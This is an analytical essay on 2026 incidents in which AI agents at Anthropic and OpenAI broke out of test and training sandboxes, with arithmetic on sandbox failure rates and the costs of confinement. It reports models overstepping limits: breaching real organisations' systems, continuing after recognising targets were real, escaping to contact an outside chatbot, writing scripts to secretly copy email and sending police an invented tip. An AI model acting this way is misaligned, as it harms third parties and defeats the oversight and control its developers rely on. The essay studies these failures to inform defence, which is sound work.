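OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations.

Anthropic had again assumed that the test machines had no internet access, and had told the models so in its instructions. But the machines, which an outside firm called Irregular provided, were connected. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew until the review.

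In the most serious case, four runs obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a model broke into one company's web application. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

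Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review found the first signs of trouble. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-generated summary, says that the company also paused training.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate depends on how often a test happened to lead a model towards a real target, so it is not a sound measure of how often the barrier fails. Four of the six runs happened because the invented company in the exercise shared its name with a real website, and a different name might have prevented all four.

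The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised this. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about newer models as a result, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

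Telling a model that nothing around it is real removes one reason for it to act with restraint. If the statement is false, the model may do more damage than it would have done with no description of its surroundings. A mistaken system definition is dangerous on a metro too, but the train doesn't change how it drives in response to the definition.

### Why a barrier's good record can mislead

A metro train pushes against its barriers only by accident, even when it is running late. Engineers can therefore use the number of barrier failures last year to help estimate next year's risk.

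Until recently, much the same was true of sandboxes. OpenAI reported in July that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but its long-running model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside. The sandboxes' good record had therefore depended partly on models stopping when they reached the limits.

Suppose a sandbox has one hidden weakness, and one in every 10 million attempts to cross the boundary would expose it.

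| | Agents that give up | Agents that keep trying |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work each day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts to cross the boundary, per agent | 1 | 600 |
| Total attempts per day | 1,000 | 600,000 |
| Average time until one gets out | 27 years | 17 days |

The agents that give up would have about an 83% chance of going five years without an escape. Their owner might then conclude that the sandbox was reliable, replace them with more persistent agents and lose control of one within weeks, even though the sandbox had not changed. The owner couldn't predict this from the 3/T rule, because it assumes that the failure rate stays constant.

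The example also overstates the sandbox's security, because the attempts in it are random. An agent that learns from each failure will find the weakness sooner, and if it can tell the other agents, they won't have to search for it.

Some people look for gaps in metro fences, such as the trespassers who climb over platform doors in France. But trespassers don't get much better at climbing from year to year, and one who finds a gap can't show it to a thousand others within an hour. Fences also rust slowly, so operators can inspect them on a schedule. A developer, by contrast, has to retest a sandbox for every more capable model, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

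### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. The models used a connection out of the test environment that had been left open, after their instructions had told them there was none. If Anthropic is right, the remedy is the fairly routine work of checking every connection before a test begins and watching the records while it runs. Anthropic says both would have helped.

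OpenAI's case fits this explanation less well, because its agents broke through a barrier that staff had tested. But some of the failure was ordinary, because OpenAI had not applied its existing programs for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI concluded this after studying the incident, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them.

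More cases have emerged since the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how agents in another company's test probed the research group's live site in October but did not reach private data.

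Anthropic found more cases when it looked beyond cybersecurity tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude models got around restrictions and misused real websites, including some run by government agencies. In one run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, but a spam filter caught it. Anthropic described the real-world effects as minimal and much less severe than those of the incidents it reported earlier.

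Configuration errors probably explain Anthropic's July cases and part of OpenAI's. Such errors are common in any large computer system, so this explanation is only partly reassuring. A gate left open beside a metro line causes harm only if somebody happens to wander through it, but an agent that is stuck on its task may look for an opening in its environment.

The best evidence that restrictions work comes from products already in use. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. If the original rate were one run in ten, a hundredfold cut would leave one in 1,000. That would be a great improvement for one user, but a million runs would still include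 1,000 attempts. The test also does not measure how well the systems around the model would withstand an attack.

### The pauses and the offline web

OpenAI's first pause in training, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks, though its largest planned runs stayed on hold longer. By September the company had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models and built what it calls an "offline world", a large stock of saved web pages in which a model can practise searching and browsing. This is enveloping in Floridi's original sense, because OpenAI gives the model surroundings in which it can work and keeps it away from everyone else's websites.

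On 20 September a model found a way out through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. Staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI paused its most advanced training again and resumed it on 1 October, as it announced on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new environment. OpenAI had left the environment connected to a few services for jobs such as logging and checking identities, much as a metro keeps maintenance gates and emergency exits. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them some access to the internet. OpenAI says it has repaired the software and tightened the restrictions.

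OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is weaker than a claim that the environment is sealed, because it allows for routes that are difficult to use, or easy to use but visible to the monitors. The second kind is acceptable only if staff can stop a run much faster than they did in September.

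Outside checks are still limited. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

Attacking the environment with the best available agents is nevertheless the right kind of test, because it pits the barrier against something that is searching for gaps. OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue this testing, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the results now count towards the safety cases for its training. However, a model in training may become more capable than the agents that tested its sandbox and find gaps they missed.

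Anthropic also restricted live internet access across its internal tests in October, and moved some tests offline or dropped them. It intends to keep the restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. OpenAI says it will train without the internet until improved safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it did not specify the improvements.

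### What confinement costs

Confining AI agents is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Physically disconnecting the data centres would cost more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that research teams would have to be stationed at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the added security would be worth it. The same article cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who considers sandboxing harder than the public imagines but solvable.

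The larger drawback is for people who want to use the agent. A model can learn how to book a hotel room from saved web pages, but it can't use them to make a real booking. Confinement therefore suits training and testing much better than it suits most of the work people want agents to do. The online shop with the faulty payment software would face a similar choice between confining an agent and letting it do the real work.

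| What the agent can reach | What it can do for the shop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the code | Repair faults in the shop's own software | Staff publish a repair with a hidden flaw |
| The copy and saved manuals | Make repairs that depend on other companies' instructions | An outdated manual leads to a bad repair |
| The copy and the live internet | Discover that the bank changed its system yesterday | The agent leaks data or misuses somebody else's website |
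| The live shop and the live internet | Repair and publish at three in the morning | The agent charges customers twice or deletes their orders |

The shop could keep the agent confined and have an employee carry out every action that affects the outside world. If the agent completes 200 tasks a day and each needs a five-minute check, the checks take almost 17 hours of staff time, or about two full-time jobs. If only ten of the tasks need anything from outside, they take 50 minutes. So the shop can save a lot of staff time by working out in advance which tasks need the open internet. Employees may also come to expect that nothing is wrong and check carelessly, just as Lyon's controllers expect to find an empty platform after each alarm.

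Some work can't be done in a closed environment. An agent that trades, for example, has to be connected to the market. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks incidents like the one at Hugging Face could easily happen in financial markets. The newspaper also describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. A list of approved addresses would block such copies, but an assistant limited to that list couldn't answer a new customer.

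Floridi's idea also suggests adapting the open systems themselves. A bank could offer agents a connection that accepts only refunds, only to the card that made the payment, and only up to €50. The shop's agent could then do useful work in the outside world without the bank having to trust its judgement. But someone has to design such a connection for every service, and a person would still need to handle unusual cases, such as a refund to a customer whose card has expired.

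Limits of this kind also work against agents that nobody has confined. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including some that anyone can download and run, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. A sandbox at OpenAI doesn't restrain those models, but the bank's limit applies to every agent that uses the connection, whoever built it.
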